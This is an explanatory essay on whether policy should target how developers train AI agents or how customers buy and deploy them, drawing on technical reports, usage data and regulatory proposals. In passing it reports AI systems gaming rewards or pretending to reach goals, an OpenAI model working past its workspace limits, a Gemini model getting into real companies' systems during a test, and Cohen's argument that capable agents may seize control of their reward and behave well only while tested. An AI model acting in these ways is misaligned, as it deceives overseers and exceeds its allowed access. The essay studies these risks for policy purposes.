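# Regulating how developers train AI agents, compared with rules on buying and deploying them

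## Agentic training and the points where policy can act on it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as a web browser or a command line. AI systems become agents partly through training, in which a developer gives a model long tasks, lets it act with little supervision, and rewards it for completing them correctly. A government that wants to limit the risks of agents can therefore regulate the companies that train them or the organisations that buy and deploy them.

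The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent made by Cursor, a company that makes software for programmers. Given a programmer's request, the agent reads the code, edits files, runs commands and searches the web until it has a result. One kind of rule could govern how Cursor trains this agent. Cursor might have to tell a regulator which tasks it trains on and what it rewards, or produce evidence of safety before a large training run. Another kind could govern who may run the finished agent and how. For example, a bank might have to have a person approve every change the agent makes to its payment systems. The training rule would take effect before the agent exists and shape the product that every later customer gets. The bank's rule would apply only at the bank, so it would not affect how Cursor uses the agent in its own offices.

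### How a model learns to finish long tasks

Training starts with pretraining, a large run in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing, code and other data. All later training is post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training, although more computing power in pretraining still helps. Agentic training is the part of post-training that rewards a model for completing multi-step tasks through its own actions.

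Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, a model that another company had pretrained, with about a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). It trained the model further on code and then began reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Cursor calls the extra training on code "continued pretraining", but it counts as post-training because it comes after the first large run. A rule aimed only at whoever performs the first run would miss Cursor, even though Cursor did the agentic training.

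One of the tasks Cursor uses to test its agent illustrates the work involved. A programmer reports, in a line or two, that a job failed "after 3 attempts" although the second and third attempts succeeded. The agent has the source code and the logs of the running system, but some of the warnings in the logs are unrelated to the fault. The cause is a build tool that rewrites the code into an older form of the language in a way that lets an error from one attempt carry over to the next.

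When a developer trains a model on a task like this one, the training environment is a workspace that contains the task, the tools and a grader. Cursor uses a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, with the whole codebase inside and controls on internet access. The model reads the bug report and writes an action, such as a command to search the logs. The environment runs the command and returns the output, and the model chooses its next action based on everything so far. An attempt can take hundreds of steps, and the full record of it is called a rollout. At the end, the grader scores the result. In the usual arrangement for coding, as described in *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the grader is a suite of tests, and the reward is 1 if the final code passes and 0 if it does not. Cursor also rewards short solutions and good engineering practice.

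The reward then changes the model, by comparison. The developer has the model attempt the same task several times, say eight, and subtracts the average reward of the group from the reward of each attempt:

A_i = R_i − (R_1 + … + R_8) / 8

If two attempts out of eight pass, the average score is 0.25. Each passing attempt gets +0.75 and each failing attempt gets −0.25. The model's weights are then updated to make the choices in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers. The updated model attempts new tasks, and the loop repeats. Cursor uses a method of this kind and credits the final reward to every step of the attempt, including the summaries the model writes for itself when the work exceeds the amount of text it can take in at once.

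A long horizon (the length of a task, in steps or in the time a skilled person would need) makes this much harder. One bad patch after hours of correct work brings the reward to zero. If all eight attempts fail, every difference is zero too, and the model learns nothing from the rollouts that use the most compute. Liu and colleagues dealt with this by saving the state of the machine after each turn and restarting failed attempts partway through. They trained Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, and tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. Its success rate rose from 49.4% to 64.0% with their method, but fell to 39.3% with the standard version of the same training. The results suggest that skill at long tasks depends heavily on deliberate design, since more reinforcement learning alone did not produce it here. This helps regulators slightly, because deliberate design is easier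 to find and ask about than an accident.

### What a reward for the outcome teaches

A reward given only at the end of a task doesn't show which steps mattered. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to identify them by returning to selected steps, substituting another action and comparing the results. Without a correction like this, training strengthens any habit that accompanies success, whether or not it helped.

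Rewarding agents only for outcomes probably encourages persistence. An attempt that stops at the first obstacle earns nothing, while one that tries five other routes and succeeds earns the full reward. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that the company designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their workspace. The new model often kept trying, sometimes past those limits, and OpenAI paused access until it had trained the model further and added monitoring. OpenAI does not describe the rewards behind this behaviour, so the link to outcome rewards is an inference, though a natural one.

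Training also shapes how a model uses tools, sometimes in ways the developer did not want. Cursor's model began using only the terminal, so the company added rewards for better behaviour. It also penalised effort, more heavily for the first few steps of a task than for later ones, so that the model would finish easy requests quickly but keep working on hard ones. Developers can evidently adjust how persistent a model is.

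Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested independence from the user directly in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*. They gave a model vague requests and a tool for questioning a simulated user, who had preferences about how the agent should ask. When they rewarded task success alone, the model's score for locating the code that needed changing rose from 38.6 to 56.8, while its score for respecting the user's preferences fell from 69.1 to 57.4. Their measure of good questioning, which depends on how much effort a session requires of the user, fell only slightly, from 43.7 to 42.5, and rose a little on a second set of tasks. This is weak evidence that outcome rewards stop an agent from asking questions, but better evidence that they make it careless of the user's wishes.

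Sun and colleagues then added small bonuses and penalties for the quality of the agent's questions and for keeping to users' preferences. The model then scored 89.3 on preferences and 75.6 on questioning. Its task score was 56.3, half a point below the version trained on success alone. The result comes from one model of moderate size, trained with simulated users, but it is evidence against the idea that an agent must ignore people to be competent.

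Some graders penalise agents for checking back with the user. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for different kinds of user, includes a user who wanted a fixed price before the agent sent an offer. The agent paused, and the automatic checker gave it zero because the offer was unfinished. The user, who still wanted to make the hire, gave it two out of five. This checker is used for testing, but if it were used in training, each update would make the agent less likely to pause. In a further experiment, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had to ask at least one question per task. It took more steps in every group of tasks but did not clearly complete more tasks in any group. *SpeakRL* (2025) leaves open whether simple outcome rewards can teach an agent to ask useful questions.

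A model may end up with a goal that differs from its training objective, which is what the reward scores. In the bug-fixing task, the objective is a passing test suite. A model that had learned to repair faults would pass, but so would one that had learned to satisfy tests by any means available, and on most training tasks nobody could tell them apart. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by driving in circles for a high score, without ever finishing the race. Heise's *Learning environments for training AI agents* gives the example of an agent that is learning to buy socks and may learn to pretend that it has reached the goal.

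Better graders reduce this problem but do not remove it. Chan and colleagues point out that even a system with a correct objective may do something completely different in a new environment. A regulator can therefore learn what the developer scored by reading the reward function, but somebody has to test the model to find out what it pursues.

### Agents, tools and scaffolds

Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic to the extent that it works out for itself how to reach a goal, affects the world without a person in between, behaves as if it were pursuing a measurable objective, and makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period. In their example, a person using a search engine for a literature review types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the text. A more agentic system takes the topic and does the rest. The search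 engine is a tool because it leaves the decisions to its user. It is also non-agentic, meaning that its makers built it to answer, predict or explain rather than to pursue goals in the world.

The same model can either answer questions or take actions. When a programmer asks Composer 2 what a function does, it should answer without taking any action. Cursor has a separate test for whether its agent refrains from editing code in such cases, so the company evidently does not take this restraint for granted.

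Agency can also come from a scaffold, which is software outside the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) distinguishes an agent's tool executions, which change its environment, from reasoning messages that leave the environment unchanged. The scaffold connects the model to that environment. The makers of AutoGPT, an early example that Chan and colleagues cite, did not have to train a model. AutoGPT chained together calls to GPT-4 until it had worked through a high-level task on the user's computer.

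Scores for Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2, which is the same model after Cursor's training, give some indication of how much training and scaffold each contribute to an agent's performance. On Cursor's own benchmark, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. Both ran in Cursor's scaffold, so the gain came from training (the extra code and the reinforcement learning together). On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of bug-fixing, Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 in Cursor's scaffold but 73.0 in its own developer's report, and Composer 2 scored 73.7. On that test, the change of scaffold, along with any other settings that differed, raised Kimi K2.5's score by nearly as much as all of Cursor's training did.

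A rule on training alone would not cover scaffolds, which anyone with access to a capable model can write. A rule on deployed agents covers the agency that comes from both training and scaffolds, but it applies only after training is over. The two sources are also hard to separate in practice. Cursor, for example, trains its model in the same scaffold that its customers use.

### From training to use

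Between the training loop and the customer's office lie several stages, and a policy can act at any of them.

| Stage | What happens to the coding agent | Policies that act there |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer builds environments, sets rewards and runs the loop | Disclosure of environments and objectives; compute thresholds; safety evidence before a run; funding for non-agentic systems |
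| Testing | The developer or an outsider measures what the model does | Required evaluations; audits |
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff use the model, before or without release | Evaluation before internal use; incident reports; protection for whistleblowers |
| Release | The developer offers the agent to others | Published safety frameworks; checks before launch |
| Purchase | A customer chooses an agent and signs a contract | Procurement rules; contract terms |
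| Use | The agent acts in the customer's systems | Human approval; sector rules; liability for harm |

A supply-side lever is a policy that targets what developers train, while a demand-side lever targets who buys, deploys or uses a system, and on what terms. The top row of the table is supply-side and the bottom two rows are demand-side. Rules on testing and release bind the developer, but they change training only if a bad result leads the developer to do more training.

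Existing law touches most of these stages. Tam's *United States* lists duties on developers in several American states, including California, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and Illinois, which will require annual independent audits from 2028. Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act and a Colorado statute typically make developers responsible for training, testing and documentation, and deployers responsible for decisions about use. British regulators have concentrated on the later stages. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) reports that when Meta launched its personal agent Muse in the UK, the financial regulator stressed that its assessment depends on what the agent actually does.

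The middle of the chain deserves more attention than it tends to get, because harm can occur there before any customer exists. OpenAI's persistent model caused its trouble in internal use. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports Google's disclosure that a Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. Procurement rules would not have applied to either case. One proposal for this stage is to make developers evaluate internal models before using them to build successors. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, considers this more practical than a ban on self-improving AI, but asks who would set the criteria. The proposal is a supply-side measure because it sets a condition on how developers build the next model.

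Later stages in the chain also feed back into earlier ones. For example, OpenAI turned failures from internal use into new tests and further training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the standard lifecycle stages but acknowledges that the properties that matter for risk are not confined to individual stages.

Developer liability has features of both supply-side and demand-side policy. The claim arises from harm in use, but the developer pays, and a developer that expects to pay may train its agents differently. The strength of that effect depends partly on contracts, which can shift the loss to the customer.

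Researchers were discussing limits on both the development and the deployment of agents before agentic training became a large business. In 2023 Chan and colleagues considered restricting the supply of agentic systems by limiting computing power, with tracking to enforce the limits, to slow the growth of agency and gain time for safeguards. They also suggested a threshold of agency above which a system could not be deployed in fields such as energy, finance, health care or criminal justice. As they framed it, the threshold would not stop a developer from training systems well above it.

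## Whether developers or customers drive the growth of agency

A limit on deployment like the one Chan and colleagues considered would also restrain training if developers trained only what they could sell, but a developer that wanted agents for its own purposes would keep training them. The effect of a rule on buyers therefore depends on whether developers or customers drive the growth of agency, and most of the evidence on that comes from companies that sell agents.

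### Three hypotheses

Supply-driven agency is the hypothesis that developers would keep training for autonomy even if customers did not ask for it. They might want agents to carry out their own research, or fear that a rival will build them first. Demand-driven agency is the hypothesis that customers pay for autonomy, perhaps because agents get more done than tools, and developers train for what sells. Supply and demand may also reinforce each other, with sales funding more training, better agents attracting new customers, and records of use providing material for new training tasks.

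All three are claims about what would happen if developers or customers lost interest. Suppose companies stopped paying for agents. Under supply-driven agency, developers would keep training them much as before. Under demand-driven agency, developers would soon spend the money elsewhere. Under feedback, training would slow down, and the resulting weaker agents would attract even fewer customers. Nobody has observed such a collapse in demand, so the argument has to rely on indirect evidence.

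| Sign | Supply-driven agency | Demand-driven agency | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | Goes first to work the developer itself needs, such as AI research | Follows the tasks that customers already pay for | Rises after sales rise, and draws on customers' use |
| Internal use | Runs well ahead of use by customers | Resembles use at similar firms outside | Runs ahead, but customers catch up as products improve |
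| Timing | Training and targets come before sales | Sales come before training | The lead passes back and forth |
| Prices | Developers give agents away, sell below cost or keep the best for themselves | Customers pay clearly more for autonomy than for chat | Prices fall as use grows, and revenue pays for training |
| Adoption | Customers leave much of the available autonomy unused | Customers use what is on offer and ask for more | Use jumps after each improvement, and training expands after each jump |

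Timing is the easiest of these signs to misread. A developer that trains an agent before anyone has ordered it may still be responding to the customers it expects to have next year, just as car makers design new models for the buyers they expect. Low prices are also ambiguous, because a company may sell at a loss to win customers who will pay later.

### What developers spend on training environments

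The best-known figure for this spending is a reported $1 billion at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, trace it to a September 2025 article in The Information, a technology news outlet. According to that article, Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments during the following year. This does not establish how much the company went on to spend.

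The sum would still be large for this market. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI laboratories, most of whom said a single task costs between $200 and $2,000. At the upper price, $1 billion would buy half a million tasks. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter, and one interviewee said a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack costs around $300,000.

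Environments are nonetheless a small part of the cost of agentic training. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, which is more than most tasks cost to buy. They also cite a projection that OpenAI will spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. Anthropic's $1 billion would be about 5% of that. The comparison mixes two companies, but it shows that measuring agentic training by purchases of environments would miss most of its cost.

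Large sums are compatible with all three hypotheses, so what developers buy is more informative than how much they spend. Barber and Denain found that demand was growing for office tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. One founder said that laboratories concentrate on work that is valuable and easy to quantify. Palazzolo reports in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* that developers pay startups for copies of Salesforce and Excel, and that one supplier, Fleet, had reached a valuation of $750 million. A copy of Salesforce, which companies use to manage their sales, is of little use for AI research. One would expect such purchases if developers were following customers.

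Startups' orders are also a biased sample of the environments used to train agents, because laboratories build some environments themselves. They do this partly to keep their training priorities confidential and partly because they have their own expertise in fields such as AI research. A laboratory that trained agents mainly to automate its own research would probably do that work in-house, where no supplier would see it. Startups' orders therefore overstate the role of customers, by an amount that outsiders cannot estimate.

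Technical convenience also explains some of what developers chose to train. They started with mathematics and coding, according to Barber and Denain, and in both a program can check many of the answers. The market for solved mathematics problems is small. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, says OpenAI built several generations of flagship models on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, because it was having trouble with pretraining. For 18 months, its gains came from post-training and from using more computing for reinforcement learning. On this account, OpenAI relied on reinforcement learning partly because it was struggling to improve its models through pretraining, which has little to do with whether developers or customers wanted autonomy.

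OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, a report written for corporate customers, gives three reasons why agents took hold in software first. Codebases supply clear context, tests make the output easy to verify, and progress in coding helps speed up AI research and development. The third is a benefit to the developer. OpenAI had no need to mention it to customers, which makes it more credible as a motive, though the company does not say how much it mattered.

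### How much laboratories use their own agents

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on its own code. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The 80% figure counts lines merged into production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company's leaders give an estimate of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experiments.

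Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code are a poor measure of progress. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower.

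Writing code is only part of building a model, so in September 2026 Anthropic published a broader index of its research and development. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages, which no outsider can examine in full.

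Readers have some reason to be cautious about such self-assessments. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the evidence on automated research in an earlier Anthropic risk report. It recommended a larger sample, different framing and more detailed answer options for the staff surveys. METR accepted the conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone.

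At OpenAI the growth is just as steep. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher used coding agents only modestly in January but by mid-August was using more than $600 worth a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. The research organisation as a whole ran 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

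Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noticed that spending per researcher at OpenAI rose sharply in late July. His best guess is that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, OpenAI's own researchers were using its most capable agent heavily weeks before any customer could buy it.

OpenAI released Codex, its agent for coding and office work, months before most of its own staff used it much, which is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which laboratories build agents for themselves and sell them as an afterthought. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, date the first limited release to April 2025. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that through August of that year, Codex accounted for less than 10% of the average employee's tokens, the units in which a model reads and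 writes text. Engineers moved most of their use to Codex by December, and lawyers and recruiters followed around April 2026, during a company-wide effort that included training sessions.

OpenAI's research targets are better evidence that developers drive the growth of agency. In autumn 2025 the company announced a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and it now says it has met that goal. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Few customers could have been asking for such a system when OpenAI set these dates, because few organisations do frontier AI research. OpenAI does argue that automated research could make advanced AI cheaper for everyone, and the targets are partly publicity. But the company has committed itself to training AI for long, largely independent research work, and it would be the main early user of the result.

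A laboratory in this position is both supplier and customer. Its researchers are a source of demand in that they want agents that finish long tasks, but they do not buy agents as a bank does. Johnston and colleagues note that OpenAI places no limit on how much its staff use, and the $600 a day is a valuation, since the researchers do not pay it. The company decides what agents its staff need, trains them, and pays for the computing.

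This internal demand counts here as part of the supply side, because it would continue for a time even if outside customers lost interest. How long it continued would depend on funding. Computing on this scale costs billions, and a laboratory has to get the money from customers or from investors who expect customers. Growth in agency driven by developers alone therefore depends on how long investors would pay for agents that no outside customer wanted.

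Developers are also driven by rivalry with other laboratories, which has little to do with customers. Anthropic says it expects that it would slow or pause frontier development if other leading developers verifiably did the same, which implies that it continues partly because they do. The statement is only a declaration of intent and covers frontier AI in general.

### What customers use

Johnston and colleagues compared three groups of people who could use either ChatGPT or Codex. Their June 2026 figures show how far customers were behind OpenAI's staff.

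| Group | Used Codex in the past four weeks | Codex share of all output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff | Almost all | 99.8% |
| Users in other organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| Individual users | Under 1% | 16.5% |

This table supports opposite conclusions depending on whether use is measured in people or in text. Hardly any individuals and fewer than one in five organisational users had used the agent, but agents already did most of the work in organisations when measured by text. The difference comes from a minority of very heavy users. Among engineers outside OpenAI, Codex produced 26.8% of the average engineer's output but 88.3% of their combined output. The division between the two products is also rough, since ChatGPT can use tools as well.

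The same unevenness appears between companies. OpenAI ranked its corporate customers by output per active user and compared the top tenth with firms in the middle. The top firms generated 2.6 times as much per user in January 2026 and 8.3 times as much by June, although both groups had access to the same models. Most firms evidently leave much of the available autonomy unused, as one would expect if developers were adding autonomy faster than customers demanded it. But a small group of firms uses agents very heavily, and a developer guided by revenue might reasonably train for that group and ignore the rest.

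Customers handed over longer tasks as the models improved. The share of individual Codex users who sent at least one request that Johnston and colleagues' classifier judged to be more than eight hours' work for an experienced person rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. The figures come from a small sample of users who let OpenAI train on their data, and one such request in a month was enough for a user to be counted. Still, a twelvefold rise in five months suggests that many people want more autonomy from agents once it is available. It does not show that they wanted it beforehand, so it fits the feedback explanation somewhat better than the demand-driven one.

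Growth in the number of users is weak evidence for a similar reason. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure of more than 5 million weekly users, over six times as many as when the company launched the desktop app in February. Johnston and colleagues mark that launch on their growth chart, along with the opening of Codex to OpenAI's Free and Go plans. Use rose after OpenAI made the agent easier to get and, for some people, free. People who use a free product may not be willing to pay for it.

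The Next Web points out that every statistic in the Codex paper comes from OpenAI, which has a financial interest in promoting the product. OpenAI also chose what to measure and publish, and two of the paper's academic authors worked on it as paid contractors. The numbers may still be accurate, and some are unflattering, such as the tiny share of individuals who use Codex.

Evidence from outside the laboratories shows slower growth. In a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 40% of respondents at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion said their organisation was scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, the survey drew 1,719 responses in May and June 2026, and no more than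 12% of respondents were scaling agents in any single business function. The share was 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

McKinsey does not make AI models, so its survey is independent of the developers, but it advises companies on AI and its respondents are describing their own firms. Tinkoff and colleagues also describe organisations as starting to deal with the costs of AI while still trying to capture more of the benefits that individual workers get from it. Buyers in that position are interested in agents but have no urgent need for them. The flat figure for smaller firms counts against the view that general business demand is driving developers.

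The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* attributes 4.5% of all public commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, to Claude Code. That is 2.6 million commits a week, which amounts to substantial use outside Anthropic and confirms that programmers want coding agents. It does not show whether Anthropic would have trained one without that demand.

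### Why revenue does not settle it

Fast growth in revenue from coding agents does not show that customers drive the growth of agency, because it would occur under all three hypotheses. If Anthropic had built a coding agent purely to speed up its own research and then put it on sale, programmers would have bought it and revenue would have grown quickly. Revenue would have grown just as quickly if Anthropic had built the agent because programmers were asking for one. If there were feedback between developers and customers, revenue would also rise, and part of it would pay for the next round of training.

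Revenue can also multiply without any increase in the number of customers, because agents use far more computing than chatbots on long tasks, and customers who pay by the token pay more when they move work from chatbots to agents. Some of that growth reflects willingness to pay for finished work, and some reflects how long the agents run. How developers respond to falling revenue would be more informative. If a developer cut agentic training after a bad year for sales, that would support demand-driven agency, whereas continued spending would be better explained by supply-driven agency.

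The closest thing to such a test so far came in August 2026, when OpenAI restricted work on Astra to more secure research environments because the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the computing it gave to reinforcement learning and related work on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. Work on other models expanded and used about 85% of the computing this freed. OpenAI concludes that computing stays valuable under new controls and moves to other uses. A laboratory evidently has plenty of other training it wants to do at any moment. But OpenAI still expected to sell its models, so the episode cannot show what it would do without buyers.

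### How far the evidence goes

For coding and office work, feedback between developers and customers best explains the growth of agency. Developers buy copies of the software their customers use, heavy users adopt new capabilities quickly, and companies such as Cursor turn users' data into training tasks. For agents that do AI research, supply-driven agency is more plausible, because the laboratories set the targets and are the main users. Demand-driven agency explains too little on its own, because typical customers lag far behind what developers already offer. This evidence does not establish how much agentic training would continue if customers stopped paying, and there is too little evidence on prices to answer that question.

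Developers already hold most of the data needed to settle whether they or their customers drive the growth of agency. The most useful data would be a breakdown of training spending by type of task, including environments built in-house, with the dates when spending on each type began and when the first related sale was made. If AI research tasks took a large and early share, the case that developers drive the growth would be much stronger. Dates of internal access for each model would replace guesses like Willison's. Comparing what agents cost to run with what customers pay for them would show whether developers are subsidising autonomy.

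Some of this information could come from people outside the companies. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own employees. They could check the internal figures if their remit covers spending. The US Census Bureau, which doesn't sell AI products, already surveys firms about their use of AI. It could ask which firms pay for agents, how much autonomy they enable, and whether they would pay the same for a system that only answered questions.

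## Defining the training a rule would cover

A rule on agentic training has to specify which training it covers. The term "reinforcement learning" is too broad, because developers also use the technique to make chatbots more helpful and to teach models mathematics. It is also too narrow, because a model can learn to act as an agent by copying another agent's work, without any trial and error of its own.

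Researchers have proposed drawing the line by what a system is designed to do, by properties measured inside it, or by how many steps it takes without a person. A regulator could also go by features of the training process. Five cases help to compare these approaches:

- **Rated chatbot.** People rate a chatbot's replies, and the developer trains it to give replies that people rate highly.
- **Single-answer mathematics.** A model reasons at length about a problem and gives one answer, which a program checks. Correct answers earn a reward.
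- **Eight-hour coding environment.** A model uses tools on a task that would take a skilled programmer eight hours, and a grader scores the final code.
- **Transcript copier.** A developer trains a model to reproduce the actions in another agent's rollouts. There is no reward.
- **Scaffolded predictor.** A developer trains a model only to predict text, and somebody else puts it in a scaffold that lets it act.

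A good definition would cover training an agent in a coding environment. It would probably also cover training a model to copy an agent's transcripts, because that model may end up behaving much like the agent. It would leave out training a chatbot and training a model on mathematics. Rules on deployment are a better fit for a predictor that becomes an agent only when scaffolding is added after training.

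### What the system is designed to do

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), by Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell, would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". Cohen, a computer scientist at Berkeley, discussed the definition of these agents in a September 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy. It covers an algorithm designed to make plans and to prefer plan A over plan B if it expects A to do more for a given goal over a long time horizon. Cohen's central example is a system trained by reinforcement learning to be good at achieving long-term goals.

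The concern is that an advanced system that aims to get as much reward as possible can expect more of it by taking away people's ability to withhold the reward or switch the system off. Cohen's fuller argument has several conditions. The system must form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and gather information when the expected benefit justifies it. It must be able to experiment, at little loss to itself, with the signals that measure its performance, and must not rule out in advance that tampering with them would increase its reward. Finally, there must be some course of action that would defeat human control.

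The condition about tampering is the easiest to dispute. A model rewarded for repairing faults might learn to repair them without learning to pursue the reward itself. Cohen answers that a system that considers different possibilities for what brings reward should perform better in a complicated world, so highly capable systems are likely to be of that kind. This argument from incentives is more convincing for systems far beyond human ability than for a coding agent that fixes bugs.

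Cohen and his co-authors do not trust safety tests to settle whether an agent would escape human control. To find out, a tester has to give the agent a chance to escape, and a capable agent might take it. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), from the research centre where Cohen was a fellow, presents this as the central dilemma of testing. A fake opportunity is safer, but an agent that recognises the fake has a reason to behave well until its release. Cohen expects fake opportunities to work on weaker agents, perhaps for years, and then to fail on the first agent that sees through them. If he is right, a long record of passed tests would be no evidence about that agent. The argument is weaker for agents that cannot tell a test from real work, and testers can still learn a good deal about those agents.

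This is why the proposal is a ban and not a testing requirement. Cohen and colleagues also propose mandatory reporting and strict controls on the resources needed to build such agents. Regulators would treat an agent as dangerously capable if its developer had used enough resources, such as computing power, that it might be. They would not have to prove that the particular agent was dangerous.

"Designed to" and "long" would both be hard to apply in a statute. A developer could say it designed its agent to write good code and had no long-term goals in mind. The regulator would then have to infer the design from the training, such as a grader that scores only the result of eight hours' work. The definition also covers systems that would do no harm. Cohen accepts that some long-term planning agents would be safe, and even "magnificent", but argues that nobody yet knows how to build them.

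### What probes find inside the model

If an agent can hide its tendencies in a test of its behaviour, a regulator might examine its internal workings instead. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring agency separately from intelligence, on three dimensions:

- **Preference rigidity** is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences and patterns of decision from one task to another.
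- **Independent operation** is how far it proceeds without human oversight, making reasonable assumptions from the context where it could have asked.
- **Goal persistence** is how far it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles, changing its strategy when the first one fails.

They would read these from the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it works. A researcher runs the model on scenarios that call for more or less of, say, persistence, and trains a simple classifier called a linear probe to tell the two apart. The probe yields a direction in the space of activations. Reading how far the activations lie along that direction gives a score, and pushing them along it should change the behaviour:

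h′ = h + αv

Here h is the model's activations at one layer, v is the direction for persistence, and α is how strongly the activations are pushed in that direction. Boddy and Joseph call the control an "agency slider" and would calibrate it so that α = 1 moves the probe's reading by one standard deviation. Regulators could then set a ceiling on each score and forbid further development above it, or set different limits for different uses. An agent in critical infrastructure, for example, might have low independence and rigidity but high persistence.

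Boddy and Joseph did not build the sliders, and they acknowledge that the approach needs empirical validation. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) reports a similar experiment with mixed results. Yap built probes for five traits in a Qwen model and steered it in 50 short scenarios. Steering for autonomy worked well. The model's requests for the user's help fell from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario, while its other tool calls rose from 0.30 to 2.10. Steering for persistence failed at every strength. However, Yap measured persistence by counting turns, and the scenarios lasted at most five, so the experiment could hardly have shown whether an agent keeps going for hours.

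Two other results from the same experiment are more worrying for a regulator. All five directions mainly changed the same underlying tendency, whether the model acted alone or deferred to the user. If that holds for other models, nobody could reduce independence while keeping persistence high, as the infrastructure example requires. Yap also found that a probe can predict a trait well without providing a way to control it. The probes for attitude to risk and eagerness to use tools predicted their traits almost equally well (R² of 0.795 and 0.792), but pushing along the risk direction only suppressed the model's activity and never redirected it. Yap worked alone and studied a single model, so these findings need to be replicated.

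A model's goals are even harder to identify. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that there is no established method for attributing goals to agents. They had a language model walk through small grids to a target square. When they left a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of attempts, and an observer might have concluded that it wanted keys. Probes recovered a rough map of the grid and some of the model's planned moves, but the model did not store the map in the linear form that Boddy and Joseph's probes are built to read. The grid task is also very different from eight hours of programming.

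*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports evidence that a model keeps to a goal by repeatedly inferring it from the text in its context, rather than by carrying forward a fixed internal record. If so, persistence would depend partly on which text the scaffold keeps in that context, and the same model could score differently on persistence in two products.

A probe also can't be used until there is a model to examine, so a regulator could use one to stop a training run partway through or to block a release, but not to decide whether a planned run needs approval.

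### How many steps the agent takes alone

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, proposes regulating what agents do, regardless of how developers built them. Designers can exclude actions that are dangerous in themselves, such as launching a weapon. The remaining danger comes from long sequences of individually harmless actions. Under the proposed rule, an agent may take T steps without human involvement once there is enough evidence that every sequence of T − 1 steps carries very low existential risk. After T steps, it must stop or continue under careful human supervision.

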